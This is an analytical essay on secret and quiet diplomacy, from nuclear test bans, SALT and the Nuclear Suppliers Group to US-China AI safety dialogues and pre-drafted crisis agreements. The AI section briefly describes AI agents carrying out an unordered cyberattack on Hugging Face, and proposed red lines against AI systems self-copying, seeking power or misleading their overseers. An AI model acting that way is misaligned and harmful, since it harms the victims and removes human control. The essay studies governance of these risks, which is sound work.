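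China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. France held 50 in the South Pacific between 1966 and 1974. Together they held 73 tests over 17 years, about four a year, compared with almost 39 a year by the treaty's three founders from 1953 to 1958.

The treaty survived these refusals because the harm from fallout adds up across countries, so each test the founders gave up reduced the total, whatever France and China did. The treaty was much less suited to Kennedy's other aim of stopping more countries from getting nuclear weapons. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and each new nuclear power would be a danger even if all the others showed restraint.

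### Less fallout and more underground tests

The treaty's three founders have not broken its ban on atmospheric testing in over sixty years. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had fallen to about 0.005 by the end of the century. The treaty may not account for all of this decline, because the three powers might have reduced their atmospheric testing anyway after the large test series of 1961 and 1962. But both superpowers had resumed testing after their earlier voluntary suspension, which suggests that the formal commitment made a difference.

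The arms race continued with underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union together conducted roughly 1,300 of these before they stopped, the great majority after 1963. The American military had made its support for the treaty conditional on further testing and better monitoring, so ratification depended partly on continuing to test.

The effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is harder to measure. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty helped to slow the spread by making tests much more expensive. Kennedy's forecast turned out to be far too high, but probably more because of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty than the test ban. India, a party to the test ban, tested its first nuclear device in 1974 without violating the treaty, because the test was underground. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had warned in 1959 that a treaty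 allowing any tests would leave a loophole for would-be nuclear powers.

### Thirty-three years to a complete ban

Talks in the Eighteen Nation Committee continued after 1963, but the Soviet Union, while still calling for a complete ban, now rejected all inspections. In 1964 most non-aligned members supported a compromise that would ban underground explosions large enough to identify from abroad. The United States did not respond to the proposal.

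Meanwhile, better detection was making the old dispute over inspections less important. In July 1965 the US arms control agency told other departments that three inspections a year would now be as effective as seven had been in 1963. Khrushchev had offered at most three, but that offer was no longer available. American military chiefs objected that small tests would go unnoticed, so nobody would know where to send the inspectors. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was more optimistic and wanted to say publicly that the United States would ask for less.

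In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1977 to 1980 they and Britain, the three founders of the 1963 treaty, tried again to negotiate a complete ban but failed. In 1991 other members of the treaty proposed amending it to ban all tests. Any amendment needed the consent of all three founders, and the United States and Britain refused.

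Negotiators finally drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a successor to the Eighteen Nation Committee. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, recounts how the conference's consensus rule blocked the text in August 1996. Supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and the treaty opened for signature on 24 September.

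Persico's *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (2026) reports that the complete ban has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications. It is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so or have withdrawn. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. The ninth, Russia, withdrew its ratification in 2023.

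Nuclear testing has nonetheless nearly stopped. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, and AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) attributes six of those to North Korea. The Soviet Union suspended its tests in 1990, the United States held its last in 1992, and the other established nuclear powers had stopped by the end of 1996. Their restraint is voluntary and now looks less secure. In October 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing, which both deny, and ordered preparations for American tests. Russia says it will test if the United States does.

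The two technical questions from Geneva are still open. The complete ban provides for on-site inspections, but none can take place until it takes effect. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed one in Namibia in 2026. Floyd also says the organisation's monitoring network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere. The US government is less sure about tests in large underground cavities, which muffle the shock. The physicist Edward Teller used this possibility to argue against a ban in 1958. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to help detect muffled tests of the kind the US accuses China of conducting.

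### Did the partial ban delay the full one?

In 1963, three governments took ten days to agree on a treaty that reduced fallout, after the larger committee had failed to produce one. They reached agreement by giving up the committee's main aim, and the treaty changed where they tested far more than how much they tested.

Burr and Montford see a "deeper failure" behind the treaty, because it made underground testing routine. Another criticism is that it weakened the campaign for a complete ban. Fallout had brought ordinary people into the movement, and there was much less of it after 1963. Governments that had negotiated partly to improve their image could now point to a treaty.

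This criticism is weak if it means that the partial treaty replaced a complete one in 1963. Khrushchev had ruled out inspections before the Moscow talks properly began. The American military opposed a ban it could not verify, and Kennedy's team believed military opposition could defeat any treaty in the Senate.

The criticism is stronger for 1965. McNamara and the arms control agency were looking for ways to relax the American terms, and the State Department favoured a complete ban unless there were overriding military objections. Strong public pressure might have helped them against the military chiefs. It would have had less influence on the Soviet government, which claimed that the obstacles were political and refused even technical talks.

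Holding out for the full ban would also have harmed people. A tentative US government study in 2001 estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States alone. The three powers would have had to keep producing fallout to maintain the pressure it created, with no assurance that a complete ban would follow.

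## Secret bargaining on nuclear arms: the SALT back-channel and the London suppliers' group

In the 1970s governments tried to keep two nuclear negotiations secret, whereas the test ban talks between American, British and Soviet envoys in Moscow in July 1963 had been public knowledge. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, broke a deadlock over missiles by meeting privately with the Soviet ambassador, without the knowledge of the official American negotiators. A few years later, seven countries that exported nuclear technology met confidentially in London to agree on conditions for selling it.

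### Why governments bargain in secret

*Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004) used game theory to compare public with private bargaining. If the public can't tell whether its negotiator shares its aims, it may judge by how tough the negotiator looks, so negotiators who know that voters are watching have a reason to be stubborn.

Suppose the other side would accept a moderate demand, which gives a country a deal worth 10, nine times out of ten. A tough demand would bring 12 but succeed only six times out of ten. The moderate demand is better for the country, with an expected value of 9 against 7.2. But if the negotiator also gains 2 in reputation by making the tough demand in public, it is worth 9.2 to him, so he makes it and the talks fail more often. In secret talks he gets no credit for being tough, so he makes the moderate demand. But secrecy also lets a leader who wants a deal more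 than the country does, perhaps because an election is coming, give away too much before anyone can object.

Governments may also want to keep the result informal. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that informal agreements let governments avoid ratification, act quickly and quietly, and change the terms later. But these agreements are less credible than treaties, because a state risks less of its reputation on a promise that few people know about.

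Secrecy can also help enforce a public agreement. A government whose spies discover a hidden nuclear plant may say nothing, to protect its source. Carnegie and Carson's *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that states shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as the agency became better at protecting it. The number of undeclared nuclear facilities also fell. However, the states with the best intelligence gain influence over an agency that is supposed to serve all its members.

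In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can even weaken the rules. Other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought, and the cheat's rivals see the violation as more threatening. Governments that understand this expose some violations and keep quiet about others. That may protect the rules, but it also makes it easy to overlook violations by friendly states.

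The secret promise that helped end the Cuban missile crisis shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of secrecy. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would leave Turkey once the crisis was over. According to Dobrynin's telegram, reproduced in AwesomeStories' *The Secret Deal*, Kennedy said that the withdrawal would take four to five months because of NATO procedures and that the president could say nothing about it in public. When Dobrynin put the understanding in writing, Robert Kennedy rejected the paper and told him that his word was enough, as Allison recounts in *Cuban Missile Crisis Proved Compromise Is Key*. The missiles were gone by the following April. Lipson thinks the United States secured a much larger deal with a minor concession that it might have made anyway. But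 President Kennedy misled his three living predecessors about the promise, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. According to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022), two journalists close to the president also accused Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, of having wanted to trade away American bases, which was roughly what the president had just done. Kennedy's former advisers confirmed the promise only twenty years later, in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

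### The deadlock over strategic arms

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation and Vladimir Semenov the Soviet one. The delegations met alternately in Helsinki and Vienna. A year later they were stuck. The Soviet Union wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. The United States wanted to limit offensive missiles as well, because it had stopped adding to its own while the Soviet Union was building them quickly.

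Nixon needed a result from the SALT negotiations. Opposition to the Vietnam War was growing, and Congress was reluctant to keep paying for the American ABM programme, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). If Congress cancelled the programme, Nixon would lose the main thing he had to trade. News of the talks also kept leaking to the press.

On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and offered Dobrynin an ABM agreement if the two sides also froze their offensive missiles. Nixon and Kissinger did not tell senior national security officials that the talks existed. Kissinger and Dobrynin kept bargaining in private until 20 May, when Washington and Moscow announced that they would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, together with it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons.

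The back-channel produced a breakthrough in 19 weeks, after 14 months of official talks. Secrecy was one reason. Kissinger also spoke for the president and could decide things a delegation would have had to refer to Washington. He and Dobrynin handled other disputes too, so they could link progress on one to progress on another. In *A Key Point in Our Relationship*, by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Kissinger's aide William Hyland recalls that Kissinger planned that January to use the private channel for both SALT and the status of Berlin, while signalling to China that the United States was ready for a major move. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger credits the channel with the approach to SALT in May, an agreement on access to Berlin in September and the announcement of a summit in October. He had good reason to praise his own method, but the Office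 of the Historian also calls the channel key to progress on the hardest US-Soviet issues.

### What the official negotiators did not know

Early that May, Semenov raised Kissinger's proposal with Smith, who had never heard of it. Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to complain that "our channel is not working properly", according to the State Department's record of the call. The Soviet delegation evidently knew more about American policy than the American delegation did. Semenov could have compared Smith's answers with Kissinger's and pursued whichever was better for Moscow.

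Semenov's approach suggests that the delegations could have finished the work if Nixon had given Smith the same authority as Kissinger. It is weak evidence that Smith could have reached the same deal through the official talks, because Semenov was responding to an offer that Kissinger had already made.

Kissinger finally told Smith shortly before the announcement. According to *Memorandum of Conversation*, Smith distinguished the product from the process and warned that NATO governments would not react well to the process. He suggested telling the British and Japanese governments in advance. He also asked whether Dobrynin had shown any interest in banning ABM systems altogether, and Kissinger said Dobrynin had not. Kissinger described his approach as committing both sides to a deal before they had agreed on all the "legalities".

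When Dobrynin asked whether the freeze would include missiles on submarines, Kissinger had left the answer open, and the May announcement did not mention submarines. Smith's delegation later proposed freezing submarine missiles too. The Soviet side resisted, and the two delegations argued over it until the following spring while Soviet shipyards went on building missile submarines.

Kissinger personally secured the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's agreement to include submarines, but with high limits, on a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972. The final text allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 on 44. To build up to these limits, each side had to retire older launchers, mostly on land.

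A more careful negotiator would probably have raised submarines at the start, though this might not have produced a lower Soviet limit. The United States was not building missile submarines at the time, so it had little to offer in return for a Soviet halt. The American military also wanted freedom to develop a new submarine. The vague wording delayed the United States and left it without a clear negotiating position, but nobody can say how many Soviet missiles it added.

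The communication problems continued after the private talks of 1971. The Office of the Historian says the messages between Smith and Kissinger often showed "a dialogue of miscommunication". *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador* (Burr, 2007) introduces the jointly published American and Soviet records of the channel, which show how Kissinger and the ambassador kept the US secretary of state uninformed. In 1971 few American officials could check even their own government's account of a meeting, which historians can now compare with the Soviet one.

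### What Congress did with the result

In Moscow on 26 May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country's missile defences indefinitely, and an interim agreement that froze offensive launchers for five years. The Senate approved the treaty in August by 88 votes to 2. The administration also sent the interim agreement to both houses of Congress, because a 1961 law required congressional approval for any limits on US armed forces.

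Senators objected more to the second text. If both countries used their full allowance of submarine launchers, the Soviet Union would have 2,358 missile launchers and the United States 1,710. Nixon could answer that the United States had more bombers and was putting several warheads on each missile, neither of which the agreement limited. Congress approved the agreement, but it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking the president not to accept any future treaty that set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The next SALT treaty, signed in 1979, set equal totals.

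The inequality came mainly from the decision to freeze forces when the Soviet Union had more launchers, and public talks might have produced the same terms. Secrecy did more damage later, when Jackson accused Kissinger in June 1974 of hiding understandings about submarine missiles from Congress. Kissinger and Dobrynin had agreed on a written clarification in the summer of 1972, because the published text was unclear about whether new missiles on old diesel submarines would count. Nixon had also privately assured the Soviet leaders that he did not plan to use the 54 additional submarine launchers the agreement allowed the United States. Kissinger denied making a secret deal. Congress would probably have welcomed the clarification, since it closed a loophole that would have helped the Soviet Union, but Kissinger made it look like a concession by concealing it.

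### Seven suppliers and one reluctant member

The London group was formed in response to India's first nuclear test, in May 1974. India had used a Canadian reactor and American *heavy water* (a liquid that such reactors need), both supplied for peaceful purposes. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy".

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, already restricted exports. A supplier could sell nuclear material and equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only under *safeguards*, meaning IAEA checks that the buyer is not using them for bombs. The treaty did not cover technical know-how, including how to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel (*reprocessing*). Both processes can produce material for a weapon. France, a major exporter,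 had not signed the treaty.

Kissinger's advisers gave him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters. He chose the small meeting, according to *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), by the National Security Archive. He told his staff that he did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" when the spread of nuclear weapons threatened other countries before it threatened the United States.

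The United States approached Moscow in October 1974 about a meeting of nuclear suppliers. By December the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend. West Germany would come only if every important supplier did, and Japan had not answered. The group therefore depended on France. American officials had already noticed that no exporter would insist on safeguards if it expected France to sell the same equipment without them. One capable holdout could undo an effort to control dangerous AI systems in the same way.

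The French government had reasons to attend the suppliers' group. It wanted to remain the only nuclear power on the western European mainland, its civilian programme used enriched uranium from the United States, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had become more worried about proliferation than American officials realised. But French diplomats feared that other countries would see the group as a cartel of the nuclear "haves", and that the other suppliers would press France to adopt policies it disliked.

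In April 1975 Kissinger accepted three French conditions in writing. The group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and its meetings would be informal and confidential. These conditions let France take part without accepting any obligation under the NPT. The seven governments met in London on 25 April.

### The guidelines of 1975

By November 1975 the seven had agreed on a set of guidelines. The text was not an international agreement but a list of "common policies" that each government would carry out under its own laws. Before selling anything on an attached "trigger list", which ran from reactors to enrichment equipment, a supplier would require:

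- a promise from the buyer not to use it to make a nuclear explosive, including a supposedly peaceful one;
- IAEA safeguards on the items it sold;
- physical protection against theft.

Suppliers would also show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and would consult each other about sensitive cases.

The hardest dispute was about how much the safeguards should cover. Canada wanted *full-scope safeguards*, meaning that suppliers would sell only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. Otherwise a country could buy an inspected reactor and build an uninspected one next to it. France refused because it thought such a rule would in effect impose the NPT's obligations. It proposed that safeguards should also apply to any material produced in an exported plant, but this did not cover plants a country built by itself. The United States had favoured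 Canada's approach but did not want to isolate France. The French had predicted that the group could agree only on the least common denominator, and the American negotiator, George Vest, had replied that this was the nature of such activities.

Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons with its own technology. The guidelines also left out *dual-use* goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network was trying to buy inverters for uranium enrichment machines. Inverters, which regulate electric power, were not on the trigger list.

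The guidelines still seem to have changed some behaviour. In December 1976 France announced that it would stop exporting reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed the next year. In 1978 France withdrew from a contract to build such a plant in Pakistan, although the group's rules did not cover existing contracts. American pressure outside the group was probably the main cause. West Germany kept its large nuclear deal with Brazil.

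### From "secret cartel" to 48 members

The group added seven members in 1976 (Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia), but it kept its guidelines confidential. The secrecy made the group look worse to countries that bought nuclear technology, because they could see that the exporters were meeting but could only guess what had been agreed.

In September 1977 the members decided to send the guidelines to the IAEA, which published them in February 1978. The National Security Archive finds that the US State Department had been reluctant to make them public, partly because readers would see that the text did not require full-scope safeguards. The department accepted publication to answer fears of a "secret cartel".

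The group then stopped meeting. President Jimmy Carter's administration had reopened the argument about full-scope safeguards, and France had talked of leaving because the group had achieved its purpose. The group decided by consensus, so the others could not outvote France, and nobody could force the members to meet. For the next thirteen years, governments used the published guidelines as a reference for their own export rules, and the United States asked suppliers one by one to block particular sales to countries such as Pakistan.

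The Gulf War of 1991 exposed how far Iraq's secret weapons programme had advanced, partly with dual-use equipment from Western companies. The suppliers met again that year, and in 1992 they adopted controls on dual-use goods and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. France joined the NPT the same year, which removed its old objection. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses newly released archives to argue that the group was incomplete at its creation and became a working system only in the 1990s. He traces much of the delay to France.

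On this account, the secret talks of 1975 produced a partial agreement, which took another seventeen years and a war to complete. But the alternative in 1975 was probably no agreement that included France, and later negotiators already had a list and a habit of consultation to build on. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

Countries outside the group still complain about it. The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries argue that a group they did not choose has restricted that access. The group weakened its case in 2008, when the United States persuaded it to exempt India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. India has never joined the NPT, and its nuclear test had prompted the first London meeting. States that had given up nuclear weapons could fairly object that they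 had accepted stricter conditions than India. India applied for full membership in 2016, and China blocked the application under the consensus rule, which the founders had adopted for France.

### Did the promises have to become public?

Both secret negotiations ended in published texts, but for different reasons. The London guidelines were in use confidentially for about two years before the suppliers published them. The few members could usually find out when another supplier sold something as large as a reactor, so they did not need publicity to check on one another. Publication mattered more for countries outside the group and for the guidelines' survival. After the meetings stopped, officials in each country could still cite a known text, and new suppliers could adopt it without joining a group.

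The 1972 arms limits could hardly have stayed secret. They required Congress's approval, shaped military budgets and bound two large bureaucracies for years, and American officers had to know the limits to obey them.

Some secret promises hold. The promise to remove the missiles from Turkey held because the withdrawal was a single act that took a few months and that Soviet officials could verify. The secret protocol to the Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939, which divided eastern Europe between the two countries, also worked at first. Lipson points out that the pact gave both sides immediate gains but was not useful for any promise of future cooperation. Germany invaded the Soviet Union 22 months later. Moscow denied the protocol's existence until 1989.

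Publishing a promise can also help it last without making it law. The US Senate never approved the 1979 SALT treaty, and Ronald Reagan campaigned against it, but as president he said that the United States would not undercut existing arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The United States first exceeded the treaty's limits in late 1986, a year after the treaty would have expired. Each government accused the other of violations during those years, but both were arguing about the same published numbers. Keeping roughly to the limits also suited both militaries, so the published text was only part of the reason the limits lasted.

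A promise of lasting restraint needs publicity more than a one-time exchange does, because it has to survive changes of government and many people have to carry it out. A new president may not know about a private assurance or feel bound by it. These reasons apply to the finished agreement, so the negotiations need not be public. Edward House, an adviser to President Woodrow Wilson, made the same distinction after the First World War. When the British and French leaders refused to give up secret agreements, House replied that Wilson had no objection to confidential talks as long as the resulting treaties became public.

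### Legal limits on secret agreements

Wilson's idea survives in Article 102 of the UN Charter. Members must register all their treaties and international agreements with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. A state cannot rely on an unregistered agreement before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice.

This is a weak penalty. The agreement stays valid, as the court confirmed in 1994 in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, and two governments that want to keep an agreement secret are unlikely to take each other to court over it. Lipson observes that the rule would influence how states write their agreements if the court were a powerful enforcer. Article 102 also does not apply to agreements without legal force, so states would not have had to register the London guidelines with the UN.

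In August 1972, the month the Senate approved the ABM Treaty, Congress passed the Case Act. Senators had learned in the years before that presidents had made secret military commitments abroad. The act required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every international agreement that had not gone to the Senate as a treaty. Congress required only notification because there had never been a majority for requiring its approval. The administration could send sensitive texts to the foreign affairs committees in confidence.

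The act did not cover non-binding agreements, so the executive branch could avoid it by making an agreement non-binding. Bradley (2023), the first empirical study of such agreements by the United States, identifies two main kinds: joint statements, like the SALT announcement of May 1971, and more formal written arrangements that are explicitly non-binding. The executive branch also followed the existing rules poorly. Researchers who sued for government records found many agreements that it had reported late or never published, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*.

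Congress amended the act in December 2022, effective September 2023. At least once a month, the secretary of state must now give Congress a list of new agreements, including "qualifying non-binding instruments" (summary in the Congressional Record, 2022). An instrument qualifies if it can reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of one of the foreign affairs committees asks for it in writing. The secretary must also supply the text and explain its legal authority, and the State Department must publish much of what it sends (Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*).

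A written understanding on AI between the State Department and another government would therefore probably have to go to Congress even if it had no legal force. The law still allows some secrecy. It does not require publication of classified texts, and it exempts non-binding instruments that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies make under their own authority. It also relies on officials to report what they have promised, and they may have no text to send, as when Robert Kennedy refused to accept one from Dobrynin.

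## Unofficial dialogues and quiet preparation for an AI agreement

Most participants in quiet talks on AI safety between the United States and China meet in *unofficial dialogues*, often called "Track II". Scientists, retired officials and company staff use these meetings to compare views without representing their governments, whereas Henry Kissinger could speak for the president when he met the Soviet ambassador alone.

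Governments may also be preparing in secret. Public evidence cannot show how much, because a fully drafted treaty that was kept hidden would leave the same public record as no draft at all. The American and Soviet records of Kissinger's 1971 talks appeared together only in 2007. The known cases of quiet AI diplomacy are those whose participants wanted publicity or failed to avoid it, so they may not be typical.

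### Scientists and their red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have the most prominent participants. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and employees of Anthropic, ByteDance and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. A few signatories worked for state bodies in China or Singapore, but none was a serving American official.

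| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Joint research and policies against unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safeguards against deceptive AI, and red lines that an international body could help verify |
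| London, 2026 | Coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
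- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

They wanted governments to register large training runs and to allow a country into world markets only if its rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines.

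Such lines are hard to apply without a way to measure whether they have been crossed. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 in a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, but a government could still argue that the losses were not "serious".

The Venice signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked national safety authorities to agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and *tripwires*, meaning warning levels that call for a response. Participants at the London meeting warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

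The official text that most closely matches the red lines is the statement ministers signed in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. Three of the five red lines, on weapons, self-copying and deception, resemble the ministers' examples of severe risk. But Anthropic's safety policy had covered weapons and self-copying since 2023, so the ministers could have taken those ideas from elsewhere. China did not sign the statement, although the scientists had presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials in person. IDAIS reports that those officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account of a private meeting.

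Later appeals have had no visible result. Wilkinson and colleagues note that more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global red lines in September 2025. The campaign gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on them, but governments have not come close to doing so. In October 2026 about 400 scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*).

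The evidence of influence on institutions is better. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a group of Chinese experts with international connections developed the China AI Safety and Development Association after the Bletchley summit, partly so that China could take part in global discussions of the most serious AI risks. The experts the association brought to prominence seem sincerely worried about those risks. This is a real change, though the association still has no power over Chinese companies.

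### Security experts and company staff

The longest-running US-China dialogue on AI has a narrower subject, AI and international security. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In the first years, the two teams met quietly in neutral countries, funded by two private foundations (Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024)).

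The US and Chinese governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable given the pace of AI. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the organisers of an unofficial dialogue attribute its survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". They see it as a place to test ideas before governments have taken positions.

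Brookings makes one specific claim of influence. The two teams had agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and a speaker at an event recorded by Brookings (2025) was "proud to say" that Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima in November 2024. The timing is consistent with influence, but the United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so American officials did not need the dialogue to think of it. The Chinese experts may have helped by showing that Beijing would probably accept it. Proving that would require a memo or the testimony of an official who used the experts' work, and neither is public.

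A second product of the dialogue reflects less well on it. In August 2024 the teams published parallel glossaries of AI terms because they had found that missing definitions kept them from understanding each other. Two years later, the two governments could not agree on what to call the technology in their own announcements.

In July and October 2023, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva without publicity. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, led the talks. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* cites the newspaper's report that the governments knew about them. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, while ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu stayed away, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced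 Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Only the American side could therefore describe its own companies' practices. The meetings are not known to have produced an official text.

Technical talks also risk teaching a rival how to build better AI. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Washington research group IAPS, recommends subjects that carry little of this risk, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally or keeping several AI systems safe when they interact.

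### Singapore's scientific exchange

Singapore's government has brought a larger group together in public. It held its first two scientific exchanges on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the results in July 2026 as the 2026 Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The effort overlaps with IDAIS, whose four founders all sat on the steering committee.

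The contributors included staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and a Chinese government research institute, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. None listed a US government agency as an affiliation. Still, Chinese contributors worked with several members of the safety institutes' network, which China does not belong to.

The agreement is about which research matters most. Bengio and colleagues cover risk assessment, safe development and control of AI systems. In 2026 they added society's ability to withstand failures, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. They also ask for two things to address loss of control: red lines that testers can measure, and tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an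 agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it.

Rivals can agree on such an agenda because, outside sensitive intellectual property, research on managing AI's risks benefits everyone and gives away little competitive advantage. For the same reason, the Consensus is limited evidence about whether rivals could strike harder bargains. Its contributors describe it as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", and neither government mentioned it in the September 2026 announcements on AI. Some of its advice on testing resembles the guidance that the safety institutes published the same month, but several institutes worked on both, so either document may have influenced the other.

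### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare texts before a crisis, to save time when one comes. A shock weakens political resistance only briefly, and negotiators who start from nothing may use up that time arguing about definitions.

Their "off-the-shelf" agreement would have a fixed core. States would settle its scope, main obligations, wording and general approach to compliance in advance. The agreement would also have modular parts, so that governments could activate the ones that fitted a banking failure, for example, and leave out those meant for a biological attack. Existing bodies would monitor or enforce the rules where possible. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to AI without waiting for a treaty.

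Agreed red lines would help governments decide when to act. Crossing one could activate a protocol, such as one for reporting a threat from AI-assisted weapons design. Wilkinson and colleagues reserve fully automatic triggers for domestic emergency powers, which would let a government demand data from a company or temporarily restrict its systems. The international agreement would still need a political decision. A treaty that took effect automatically would be faster, but governments would probably insist on weaker terms if an event outside their control could bind them.

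Back-channels would complement these texts. Large meetings are too slow for an emergency, but they can produce common language and agreed red lines that a few officials could then use in private.

The central weakness of Wilkinson and colleagues' plan is that it would let states postpone the difficult questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until they decide whether to bring the agreement into force. These questions divide Washington and Beijing most. A draft would save time on definitions and procedures, but leaders would still have to agree on the main bargain during the crisis.

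The proposal's main precedent concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that replaced many ozone-destroying chemicals but strongly warm the climate. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, a complete US-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol was ready years before governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016 to phase down HFCs. Informal discussions alongside the official ones let countries explore options without committing themselves.

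The Kigali Amendment is much better evidence for early drafting than for secrecy. The United States, Canada and Mexico had proposed their amendment openly, and other governments debated it for years. No sudden disaster forced the decision. The two largest powers helped when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2013 to work together on phasing down HFCs. The final text also gave groups of countries different timetables. Negotiators could build on a working treaty and on industries that were developing substitutes, neither of which AI has.

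### Why 2008 produced rules and COVID-19 did not

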